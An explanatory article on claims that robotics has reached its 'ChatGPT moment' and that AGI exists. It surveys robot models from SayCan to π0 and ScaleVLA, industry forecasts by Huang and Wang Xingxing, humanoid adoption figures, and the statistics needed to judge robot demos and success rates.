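# Claims that robotics has had its "ChatGPT moment" and that artificial general intelligence already exists

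## The claims and the systems behind them

Since 2025, several executives and some researchers have said that robotics has had its "ChatGPT moment", a breakthrough comparable to the launch of OpenAI's chatbot in November 2022. Some have also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level ability, already exists. Others in the field reject one or both claims. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has said that the moment for robots has arrived, while Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects it in 2027 at the earliest, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026). The two debates overlapped in November 2026, when a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in number theory, completed with the help of the company's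 language model Claude. Elon Musk took this as the arrival of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no robot yet comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training. NDTV reported the exchange in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

### Three claims

LeCun answered a claim about mathematics with a fact about bodies. Whether that is a good answer depends on what exactly somebody is claiming, and people in this dispute tend to slide between three things:

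1. Robotics has had its ChatGPT moment.
2. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, are already AGI.
3. AGI exists in machines that act in the physical world.

A ChatGPT moment for robots could come without any AGI. People are still arguing about whether AGI exists four years after ChatGPT's launch, and there is no reason why a robotic equivalent should settle the question. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) describes Skild AI, a start-up with hundreds of robots running in factories, whose co-founder expects the moment to arrive one deployment at a time. The newsletter Understanding Robots points out that factory and warehouse tasks such as moving totes or folding packages take no sophisticated planning, so robots could spread a long way on narrow skills.

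Nor would AGI in a language model put a capable robot in anyone's kitchen. NDTV gives the general meaning of AGI as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to humans, and a program can do that without a single moving part. To get from there to robots one has to add a premise, namely that general intelligence includes physical skill. With the premise, LeCun's eight-year-old counts against Musk. Without it the child is beside the point. (Musk's word was superintelligence, which goes further than AGI, but the same holds.)

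Finally, suppose a laboratory has a robot with general, human-level ability, but only as a single prototype that nobody else can buy or use. This would surely be a ChatGPT moment in capability, though not in public adoption, so physical AGI implies the robotics claim if the phrase refers only to capability. The robot would not show that language models are AGI, because its generality might come from something else. Pete Florence, chief executive of the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding Robots that his latest model now generalises from its physical data as well as from its language training. He has a product to promote, but the possibility is plausible enough to justify treating the claims separately.

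### Models, harnesses and tests

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers (parameters) that training adjusts automatically. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. A language model is trained mainly to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most current language models can also take in images and use software tools.

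A robot model is also a neural network, but it learns from physical data and turns camera images and instructions into movements. Much of this data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Teleoperation can also mislead viewers, who cannot tell from a video of a robot loading a dishwasher whether a network or a person off camera was controlling it.

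A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and memory, turns its output into commands, and feeds new camera images back to the model. Two teams can run the same model in different harnesses and get different scores.

A test is "zero-shot" if the system has had no training or adjustment on the place, object or task being tested. The term is too broad to be useful alone, because people use it both for a robot handling familiar cups in a kitchen that is new to it and for a robot in a familiar kitchen given a request that nobody has made before.

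### From choosing steps to moving the gripper

Seven months before ChatGPT, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described SayCan, a Google system in which a language model directed a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had already learned a stock of short skills, each with a label such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". Ask a language model what to do about a spilled drink and it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help if there isn't one. SayCan therefore did not let the model write freely. It went through the skill labels and read off how probable the language model found each one as the next line of a plan. A second network looked at the camera image and estimated the chance that the skill would succeed right now. SayCan multiplied the two:

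$$p(c_i \mid i, s, \ell_\pi) \;\propto\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

Here *i* is the instruction, *s* the present state of the robot and its surroundings, and $\ell_\pi$ the label of skill $\pi$. The left side is the probability that running the skill makes progress on the instruction. The right side multiplies the probability that the skill succeeds from state *s* by the probability that it is the right next step. The robot ran the skill with the highest product, the software added its label to the plan, and the cycle repeated until "done" had the highest product. The language model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, did not control the arm directly.

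On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. When the same PaLM model planned without the estimates of success, correct plans fell to 67%, an early measure of how much a harness can contribute. In a real office kitchen, 81% of the plans were correct, but execution dropped to 60%. The gap was wider on 21 requests involving drawers, where every plan was correct but the robot completed only a third of the requests. Ahn and colleagues call the method zero-shot, "without additional training". The requests were new to the system, but the robot had learned its skills in the same mock kitchen and already knew the five locations.

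Language models could plan for a robot, but controlling its movements was harder. In March 2023 Google announced PaLM-E, a vision-language model (a language model that processes images as well as text). It still output commands in English, which a smaller network translated into movement, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. For RT-2, which followed in July, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained vision-language models to output the movements directly and called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

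RT-2 represents movement as text, writing each action as a row of eight whole numbers. One number marks whether the task is over, three give the gripper's shift along each axis, three give its rotation, and the last gives how far it opens. RT-2 divides each range of movement into 256 steps and gives each step its own token. The model receives a camera image and the question of what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and it outputs the eight numbers. After the robot moves a little, the model receives a new image and the same question.

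To produce the examples, Google's staff teleoperated 13 robots through tasks in three test kitchens more than 130,000 times over 17 months, according to Understanding AI. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) counts over 700 different tasks in this dataset. Brohan and colleagues mixed the demonstrations with the web images and text that the models had originally learned from, so that the models would not forget what they had learned. Under unfamiliar conditions, a 5-billion-parameter version without that earlier training succeeded in 9% of trials, compared with 44% for one that started as a trained vision-language model.

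The tests also covered each kind of novelty separately, with an easier and a harder set for each. RT-1, in the first column, is Google's earlier robot model, which has 35 million parameters and was not pretrained on language and images together.

| Success rate (%), easy / hard | RT-1 | RT-2, 5 billion | RT-2, 55 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 31 / 43 | 60 / 38 | 70 / 62 |
| New backgrounds | 71 / 9 | 67 / 29 | 96 / 48 |
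| New places | 26 / 14 | 44 / 24 | 63 / 35 |
| Average | 32 | 44 | 62 |

Every result in this table is zero-shot in some sense, yet the same 55-billion-parameter network scores from 35% to 96%. On familiar tasks, the smaller RT-1 did as well as its successor (92% against 91%). The successor's extra size and web knowledge helped only when something was new.

RT-2 learned what things are from web data, but it did not learn new motions from it. The robot could move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, which the demonstrations did not include, and at folding one. In an interview with Understanding AI, Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, recalled "huge, huge excitement" about the can but also called it a "pretty pathetic demonstration".

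RT-2 was also slow. The largest version ran in a data centre and produced one to three actions a second, while the 5-billion-parameter version produced about five. Understanding AI puts the ideal at around 50. The low rate made RT-2's movements jerky.

Hausman and four others from the RT-2 team went on to co-found the company Physical Intelligence. Its first VLA, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe in *π0*, has 3.3 billion parameters in two parts. A vision-language model of 3 billion, the "backbone", processes the images and the instruction. A much smaller "action expert" of 300 million produces the movements, 50 at a time, in what roboticists call an action chunk. The expert begins with a block of random numbers and corrects the whole block in ten rounds:

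$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1$$

*A* is the chunk of 50 actions, and *o* is the observation, which consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. The function $v_\theta$ gives the direction of correction, which the network learned from demonstrations, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished movement). The backbone runs only once per chunk because the observation stays the same through all ten rounds. The whole computation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card and produces one second of movement on a robot that accepts 50 commands a second. After training on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and further training on the particular task, π0 could fold laundry.

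In these experiments, the robots that received 50 commands a second carried out 25 actions from each chunk before computing a new one, so they used a new camera image only twice a second. The largest RT-2 model used new images about as often. π0 produces far smoother motion between images, and its computation time of 73 milliseconds means it could use new images more often, but in the published runs it did not react to unexpected events any sooner than RT-2.

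### Size against speed

Most VLAs since then combine a vision-language backbone with an action expert, as *VLALagBench* (2026) describes. Black and colleagues chose a small backbone partly because it suits real-time control. Understanding Robots reports that the largest VLAs in wide use have only about 15 billion parameters, and that such models can't necessarily plan far ahead or handle new settings. Frontier language models do better at both but are very slow at controlling robots. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), OpenAI's September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, took 7.82 minutes per task on one simulated benchmark, roughly nine times as long as specialised robot models.

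Action chunks hide part of the delay. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) explains that the more of a chunk the robot executes before the next computation, the more smoothly it moves but the later it responds to a change. If a cup starts to slide just after the camera takes an image, the robot carries on as if the cup were standing still. *UniFS* (2026) puts VLAs with backbones of at least 7 billion parameters at 5 to 10 computations a second, and puts the rate needed for stable control when things around the robot are moving at more than 50.

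Speed does not depend only on parameter count, however. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) found that a small robot model ran slower than the larger π0, because the small one took 100 rounds of correction per chunk and π0 took only four in that setup. In *ScaleVLA* (November 2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues attached an action expert to a language model with 552 billion parameters. The model uses only a fraction of those parameters for each token, and the robot reads the model's internal representation of the scene without waiting for it to generate text. A chunk took only 216 milliseconds, less than twice as long as with a 2-billion-parameter backbone. In simulated scenes with altered objects and surroundings, the system succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with at most 31.3% for backbones of 2 to 32 billion parameters. A real two-armed robot using the larger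 model plugged in a charger in nine of ten trials, compared with four of ten with the 2-billion-parameter backbone.

The result comes from only ten trials, and some of the authors work for the robot maker Galbot. Still, it suggests that a robot with access to four data-centre processors can have much of a large model's ability to generalise at a tolerable speed. It is weaker evidence about planning, because ScaleVLA gets its speed by skipping the written reasoning that large models use to work out long tasks, and that reasoning takes up most of the minutes Astra needs.

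The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends a dual system, in which a large vision-language model runs alongside a fast controller, for robots that need both. This is fairly similar to SayCan, except that the fast part is now a much better robot model. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that another reason to keep a small model on board is that the internet connection might go down.

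## What a "ChatGPT moment" for robots would mean

Robot models have improved a great deal since SayCan. Whether the improvement amounts to a "ChatGPT moment" depends on how one interprets the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The phrase grew out of the older "iPhone moment". China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reports that Huang called ChatGPT the "iPhone moment" of AI in 2023. People now use "ChatGPT moment" for the point at which a technology leaves the concept stage and spreads widely. Infobae's definition of the robotic version is stricter, requiring adoption and capabilities comparable to ChatGPT's.

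### Three readings

The plainest reading of a "ChatGPT moment" is mass adoption. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to a report by the bank UBS, cited in *When robots meet commercial reality* (O'Connor, 2026). If Huang has that sort of growth in mind, O'Connor thinks "we have much longer to wait".

A "ChatGPT moment" for robots might mean a sudden rise in capability, so that robots can do things this year that they could not do last year. The phrase can also mean generality, where one system does many tasks without special training for any of them, much as ChatGPT can write a poem and explain a tax form.

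For language models, the advance in capability came before wide adoption. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could already do many tasks it had no special training for if the user put a few examples in the prompt. ChatGPT offered an improved descendant of GPT-3 through a free chat window. Fortune makes a similar point about Huang's claim, noting that the models had existed for several years and that much of what was new was the user experience. ChatGPT's launch was therefore a breakthrough in adoption much more than in capability. The comparison is awkward because roboticists who talk about a ChatGPT moment mostly mean generality, and language models had much of that two years before ChatGPT.

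### What Huang said and what Nvidia printed

Huang made his first prediction in January 2025 at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas. "The ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the corner," he said on stage, as a recording on Dailymotion confirms. He added that "very rapid breakthroughs" would follow "in the next several years". CTech (2025) reported that he also predicted at the event that Nvidia's products would power a billion humanoid robots.

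A year later the claim had become stronger, at least in print. In a press release of 5 January 2026, NVIDIA (2026) quotes Huang as saying "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here." Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes a second written statement that replaces "robotics" with "physical AI", Nvidia's term for AI that acts in the real world, including in cars. That statement names robotaxis among the first to benefit.

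Several outlets reported a more cautious version from that day's keynote, in which the moment was "nearly here". Taiwan News (2026) and Fortune both attributed the words to Huang, and Fortune took the difference between "here" and "nearly here" as a sign that he was hedging. Huang probably never said "nearly here". In Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), the sentence belongs to a "Speaker 3", who starts talking just after Huang offers to demonstrate Cosmos, Nvidia's model for generating realistic video of physical scenes. Speaker 3 is almost certainly the narrator of Nvidia's promotional films, since the same speaker later presents Nvidia's partnership with Siemens and its new chips, each time after Huang has called for a video. TechFinitive's *Nvidia declares “ChatGPT moment” for robotics at CES* (2026) mistakenly reported the press release's wording as something Huang said at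 the event.

In the part of the keynote about physical AI, Huang himself said that the market for self-driving cars was "fully here", but he called other kinds of robots "the next era". So the claim that the moment for robots has arrived comes from a prepared quotation. Huang is still responsible for that claim, since Nvidia published it under his name, but "nearly here" is not good evidence that he had changed his mind.

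Nvidia has an obvious interest in the claim. In the printed quotation, Huang goes on to promote the company's robot processors, simulation software and models, and the release also gives the price of a new processor module ($1,999 each in orders of a thousand). The legal notice at the end lists the ChatGPT moment "being here" among the forward-looking statements, even though it is a claim about the present, but this is probably just legal caution. A bigger problem is that Nvidia describes today's robots in the same release as "costly, single-task and hard-to-program machines", which contradicts the headline quotation if the quotation is read as a claim about generality. More charitably, Huang may have meant that the tools for a breakthrough are now on sale.

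### Counting robots

On the adoption reading the claim is easy to check, and so far it is false.

The largest available figure, the number of industrial robots at work, is the wrong measure of a "ChatGPT moment". The International Federation of Robotics counted five million in 2025, up 9% on the year before, and more than 600,000 new installations, according to Market Business News. These totals cover industrial robots of every kind, which companies typically program for a single repetitive task. Factories were buying them in large numbers long before ChatGPT existed. Growth of 9% is healthy for an established industry, but it is not evidence about robots that run the new models.

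Humanoids are closer to what people have in mind. The market research firm IDC put worldwide shipments in 2025 at more than 18,000, according to Global Times, with over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. That leaves roughly 2,700 robots for everything else. Part of the demand also comes from companies that buy robots to collect data for training robots.

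Sales have since grown very fast. A Chinese industry association counted over 40,000 humanoids delivered in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *China's humanoid industry chasing ‘ChatGPT moment’ by 2028*. This would be more than four times IDC's rate for 2025, though the two bodies may not count the same things. This growth is the best evidence for the adoption reading, but it would be stronger evidence if more buyers wanted the robots for work. Unitree, which shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, said in its stock market filings that most of its customers are still universities and research facilities.

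Humanoid robots are already used in factories, but only narrowly. BMW says that Figure 02, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure, helped produce more than 30,000 cars during a ten-month pilot in South Carolina. It picked up over 90,000 sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one part every 50 seconds. The work was useful, but it was a single job, and BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage for it. In January 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that fewer than 20 companies worldwide would have humanoids in production-stage manufacturing and supply chains by 2028.

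Home use of robots is still mostly planned. 1X takes pre-orders for its NEO robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, and says that deliveries in the United States start in 2026. Market Business News notes that this is not evidence of widespread household use. NEO will arrive with what 1X calls basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it when a task is complicated or new. A count of delivered robots would therefore overstate the adoption of autonomous ones, unless 1X also published how many hours of housework its staff had supervised.

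Comparing 40,000 robots with 100 million users is unfair because ChatGPT was free and ran on computers that people already owned, whereas manufacturers have to build and ship every robot. A fairer test is whether customers put robots to work as fast as manufacturers can make them. By Wang's own account, Unitree's robots fail this test too. He told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that Unitree had held off on large-scale deployment because its robots were not yet efficient or general enough, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026).

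### A jump in capability

The claim is better supported if it only means that robots have improved quickly. RT-2 did poorly at folding a towel in 2023, and π0 could fold laundry a year later. Companies have also reported wide gaps between their new models and weaker ones. According to NVIDIA, when Skild tested its S1 model on new multi-step tasks, the success rate per step was about 66%, compared with 9% for a similar system. Figure reports success rates of 56% for its new model and 9% for a weaker one on whole household tasks in unfamiliar homes.

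These are companies' own tests, and each compares two systems at a single time. Evidence of a sudden rise would need to come from the same test repeated every year, with scores that stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. A company's new model could beat a weak rival by a large margin in any year.

A success rate per step can also sound better than it is. If each step succeeds with probability 0.66, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then the chance of completing *n* steps is

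$$P(n) = 0.66^{\,n}$$

which gives 29% for three steps and 13% for five. S1 can recover from some errors, so its real figures may be higher. Still, a robot that manages two steps in three is a long way from one that can be left alone with a chore.

### Wang's threshold

In August 2025, Wang's test of generality was that a humanoid could enter an unfamiliar place and do whatever the user told it to, according to 조 (2025), in *중 유니트리 “빠르면 3년내 로봇산업 ‘챗GPT 모먼트’*. By August 2026, he had added a numerical threshold, that robots complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, guided only by voice or text.

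This is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose that a robot visits ten strange homes and gets ten chores in each. In eight of the homes it completes eight chores, and in the other two it completes none. It has met Wang's threshold with 64 chores out of 100. More generally, if *q* is the share of tasks it completes in the remaining fifth of settings, its overall success rate is

$$S = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2\,q, \qquad 0 \le q < 0.8$$

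so *S* can lie anywhere from 64% to just under 80%. (It could be higher if the robot did better than 80% in the good homes.) Some reports leave out the condition about settings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, for example, gives the threshold as about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar environment or home. A reader of that version would expect as many as 16 more chores in every hundred.

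The threshold also doesn't specify which tasks count or how failures are distributed. A robot could score 80% by always failing at laundry and nothing else, or by failing unpredictably at one task in five. Most people could live with the first robot. The second would fail at about four of 20 daily chores, or about seven if its overall rate were 64%, and its owner would have to check all 20. Wang also doesn't set a time limit. Figure's 56% is hard to compare with the 64% because it covers three kinds of chore that Figure had trained its robot to do, while Wang's threshold is about tasks in general.

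Unitree's own robots are nowhere near a "ChatGPT moment". In the August 2026 speech, Wang admitted that they need retraining for every new task and work less efficiently than people. He attributed this to the last few centimetres of a movement, where a robot reaching for an object cannot use touch to correct small errors, so the grasp fails.

### How Wang's forecast moved

Wang has been making optimistic predictions for some time. In an interview from April 2024, which ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution* (2025) translated, he expected a large AI model for general-purpose robots by the end of 2025. Whether he was right depends on how general "general-purpose" has to be. In June 2025 he said that robots would have general abilities for shops and homes, such as tidying rooms, "within the next year or two", according to SHINE's *Unitree Robotics shares vision for China's robot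 revolution* (2025). His forecasts of the ChatGPT moment itself went first out and then back in:

| Date of speech | Wang's forecast | Implied dates | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1–3 years at the earliest, 3–5 at the latest | 2026–2030 | 조 |
| 20 August 2026 | 2–3 years at the fastest, 5 or even 10 at the slowest | 2028–2036 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 12 October 2026 | 1–2 years | 2027–2028 | China Daily |
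| 22 October 2026 | 1–3 years | 2027–2029 | Global Times |

The change between August and October was the release of GPT-6 Astra. Wang said that Unitree was trying it on all kinds of robots with very good results, and that his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough". He also expects GPT-7 next year. According to Feng's *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption*, he predicted that it will overcome the present bottlenecks. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026) quotes him making a much weaker claim: "It's possible that, say, a GPT-7 model" could do so.

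It isn't obvious why a better language model should help with the problem Wang described in August. GPT-6 may well understand instructions and unfamiliar rooms better than its predecessors, but a robot that cannot feel whether it is holding a cup will still drop it, and Astra is slow at controlling robots. A better language model could help indirectly by speeding up a development loop that Unitree is testing, in which AI writes a robot's control code, tries it out and scores the result, while people check the movements. But on 22 October Wang still described matching a model's inputs and outputs to the robot's physical actions as a central challenge.

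Salesmanship is too easy an explanation for the new forecast, because Wang gave his longest forecast the day after Unitree's shares had risen 460% on their debut, when he had every reason to sound confident. Unitree itself warned investors in October that the industry is at an early stage of commercialisation and that its shares cost 388 times earnings, about ten times the industry average. The forecasts still deserve little weight, because if one product release can take up to eight years off the upper end of an estimate, the estimate was never very firm.

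Wang He, the founder of Galbot, uses a similar threshold. He expects that by 2028 robots will handle 70% to 80% of daily chores without targeted training.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 or already here

Others compare robotics to earlier stages of language models. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* puts it at the stage of OpenAI's 2019 model, which wrote fluent paragraphs but was not much use, and notes that robots still struggle to untangle cables or chop vegetables. ChatGPT came nearly four years after GPT-2, so at the same pace robots would have their moment in about 2030. In August 2025 Wang placed the field one to three years before ChatGPT, which points to 2026–2028. *Partnering with Skild*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, treats even a breakthrough "on the scale of GPT-3", which preceded ChatGPT, as a hope that Skild's founders would fulfill if their plan worked.

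These comparisons are questionable because they assume robotics will advance at the same pace as language models. OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 largely by training a much bigger network on much more text, which was already on the internet. Skild AI (2026) says there is no equivalent "Internet of robot data", so it trains its model on videos of people and on simulations, then adjusts it with a small amount of data from real robots. If data is the bottleneck, progress will depend on how fast companies can collect or simulate it. Wang, however, argued in 2025 that the field had plenty of data but lacked a model architecture able to use it. If he is right, one good idea could bring the moment on quickly, and a timeline copied from language models would not help predict when.

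Skild is also behind the boldest claim, that the moment has already come in factories. As evidence, Tutova cites its hundreds of working robots and revenue of roughly $30 million in under six months of 2025, and concludes that Skild is proving Huang right. This evidence is not very independent, because Nvidia has invested in Skild and supplies the software Skild uses to train its models. Skild's software is also meant to control machines that include those on the Foxconn assembly lines in Houston that build Nvidia's servers. The companies themselves called Houston an "early commercial deployment", according to The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*.

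Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, was more modest in March 2026, when he compared robotics to language models "a few years ago". The company's closest thing to a general system is S1, which learns a new task from a single video. It is due for real-world deployment only by 2027, according to Crow (2026), in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*. Hundreds of robots that earn money are a commercial success, but they do not amount to mass adoption or show that one system can do many jobs without being trained for them.

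### One deployment at a time

Skild's founders argue that robots will never have a launch like ChatGPT's. Language models gained users almost as soon as they were ready, one founder said on the NVIDIA AI Podcast, but "Physical AI is not like that". Skild AI writes in a post on deployment that a general robot model is "broadly capable, but perfect at nothing". That is acceptable in a chatbot, where a bad answer wastes a few seconds of the user's time. On an assembly line a dropped part may stop production, so somebody has to adapt the model to each job until it is reliable. Sensors, safety systems and the cost of the machine are further obstacles, and Fortune also cites them as reasons to doubt that better AI will be enough. BMW's barriers and 5G coverage are a small example of the work involved. If every customer needs this sort of work, the number of robots will rise steadily and no single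 date will stand out.

The best reply is that much of the hardware is already in place. Pathak told Reuters that robot manufacturers have hundreds of thousands of machines at work, and Skild wants to put its software into them through partnerships with two of those manufacturers, ABB Robotics and Universal Robots. New software could in principle reach those machines far faster than anyone could build new ones. Adapting a model to each job may also take less work. Skild estimates that one short video can teach S1 as much as 380 hands-on examples, which a person might need 50 to 100 hours to collect. Wang expects "explosive growth" once robots pass his threshold.

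All of this depends on the software being general enough that a customer can install it and tell the robot what to do. If it becomes that general, today's slow adoption will not be a reliable basis for predicting later adoption, just as GPT-3's modest audience in 2020 was not for predicting ChatGPT's. Until then, the gradual account fits the evidence better. But that account is hard to reconcile with Skild's claim that the moment has come, because it describes a steady rise in orders rather than a sudden jump.

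## What a robot test has to show to count as evidence of generality

Whether robots can spread as fast as Wang hopes depends on how general their software is, and a single success rate cannot settle that. RT-2's scores, for example, varied widely with what was new. A test of a robot can measure at least six properties:

- novelty: whether the place, the objects or the task itself are new to the robot
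- breadth: how many different tasks one system can do
- autonomy: how much the robot does without a person controlling or rescuing it
- reliability: how often it completes the whole task
- speed, usually compared with a person's
- cost, including the data and setup that each new job needs

Generality is mostly novelty and breadth together. The other properties still matter, because a robot that manages a new chore once in 50 attempts, or only with an operator's help, can't really do it.

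Strong performance on one property is weak evidence of strong performance on the others, because developers can trade one for another. They can train a robot on nearly everything that will happen at one bench with one kind of part, so narrowing its work makes it more reliable. Moving more slowly also gives it more time to make corrections. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, gives several examples. One robot plugged in four kinds of connector without a failure but took 27 seconds over each. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads boxes, appears to be faster than people and probably succeeds more than 99% of the time, but it costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door with a key, which took impressive precision, but it oriented the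 key without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain take this as a sign that the company had trained it on that particular lock.

Reliability on one task doesn't predict reliability on another. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five robot models on the same 100 demonstrations of each task. One model, LingBot-VLA v2, opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. Another, MolmoAct2, never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder in 88% of trials.

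### One clean run

On 27 January 2026, Figure, whose humanoid had worked at BMW, released a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot, controlled by the Helix 02 model, carried out 61 actions in a row over four minutes, with no resets or human intervention. It walked around a full-sized kitchen, stacked dishes in cabinets and shut a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. Figure believes that no humanoid had completed a longer or more complex task autonomously.

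The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that nobody knows how the robot would perform in a kitchen with a different layout. The missing number of attempts is the most serious omission. A company needs only one perfect run for a video, and a robot that completes the task one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one in 20 attempts.

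Videos can mislead in other ways. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt, and Gizmodo noted that the hand of the person controlling it sometimes appeared in the frame. Tesla's competitors then began to label their videos "no teleoperation", as Figure does. Robots are usually slow, and some companies play their videos at two or four times the real speed, according to Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*. Developers can also prepare the objects. Rivière and Denain describe a robot at Berkeley that appears to assemble an IKEA shelf, although a person puts in all the screws and the last plank has special handles for the gripper.

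### Sixty-one steps in a row

Long tasks are hard because errors compound, as in the estimate for Skild's S1. On the same assumptions, a robot that gets 99% of its actions right will finish a 61-step sequence only about 54% of the time. To finish 80% of the time it needs about 99.6% per action:

$$0.99^{61} \approx 0.54, \qquad 0.80^{1/61} \approx 0.996$$

The same arithmetic applies to the dishwasher video. At 90% per action, the robot would complete the sequence about once in 600 attempts, and it is hard to believe that Figure filmed that many. At 95%, it would need about 23 attempts on average, or an hour and a half of filming plus the time to put the dishes back. So if Figure's description is honest, the video is decent evidence that Helix 02 gets well over 90% of actions right in that kitchen. But we can't tell from the video whether the robot, if it tried to do the dishes every evening,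 would succeed every time or only about once a month.

This calculation is too harsh on a robot that can correct its mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an action succeeds first time, and let *r* be the share of failed actions that the robot notices and puts right before moving on. The chance of finishing *n* steps becomes

$$P = \bigl(p + (1-p)\,r\bigr)^{n}$$

For 61 steps this gives:

| First-time success per action | No recovery | Half of failures put right | Nine in ten put right |
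|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 4% | 54% |
| 95% | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 99% | 54% | 74% | 94% |

A robot that performs 95% of its actions correctly and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes would therefore complete the whole task more often (74%) than one that performs 99% correctly and fixes none (54%). Figure credits Helix 02 with "implicit error recovery" but gives no recovery rate, so readers can't tell which row or column of the table applies to it.

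*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery separately, in simulation. The researchers selected moments when a robot had gone wrong, for instance by losing its grip or displacing an object, recreated them exactly, and had six models try to finish the task from there. UnifoLM succeeded 98.83% of the time from a clean start but only 48% of the time after a mishap. π0.5, the successor to π0, did slightly worse from a clean start (94.17%) but better after a mishap (64.4%). These numbers probably understate recovery from everyday slips, because the test excluded slips that the robot had already corrected by itself.

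In another simulator, models finished only 15% to 20% of the cases that came from their own failures, while other models finished 58% to 70% of the same cases. Selection explains some of the gap, since each model's own cases were included only because it had failed them. Still, the gap suggests that a robot that has just failed at something will often fail again in the same way, so *r* may be far lower than the robot's usual success rate.

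### Twenty trials are not many

Suppose that a company reports 19 successes in 20 trials. The obvious estimate is 95%, but a worse robot could have been lucky and a better one unlucky. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. Its lower end is the true success rate at which a robot would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this well or better:

$$20\,p^{19}(1-p) + p^{20} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.75$$

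The confidence interval's upper end, about 99.9%, is the success rate at which the robot would have only a 2.5% chance of completing 19 or fewer of 20 chores. So a score of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from one chore in four to one in several hundred.

A perfect score in a small number of trials still leaves a robot's true success rate uncertain. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 83.2%, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Distinguishing a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each, by the survey's calculation. Even if the published Helix 02 run was the first and only attempt, one success in one trial puts the lower end of the interval at 2.5%.

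Testing whole tasks helps because it requires fewer trials. Seventeen perfect runs of the dishwasher sequence would put the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate above 80%, whereas showing 99.6% reliability on a single action takes about 1,000 attempts without a failure.

All these figures assume independent trials, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share a setup or an operator. A hundred trials in one kitchen can establish how well a robot works in that kitchen, but they are closer to a single trial of whether it works in kitchens generally. For judging generality, the number to look for is how many different places the robot was tested in.

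Published research often omits basic details about its tests. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) said that papers commonly gave a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 state how many trials a success rate is based on. Definitions of success vary widely. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the robot holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another if the robot holds it for half a second in simulation.

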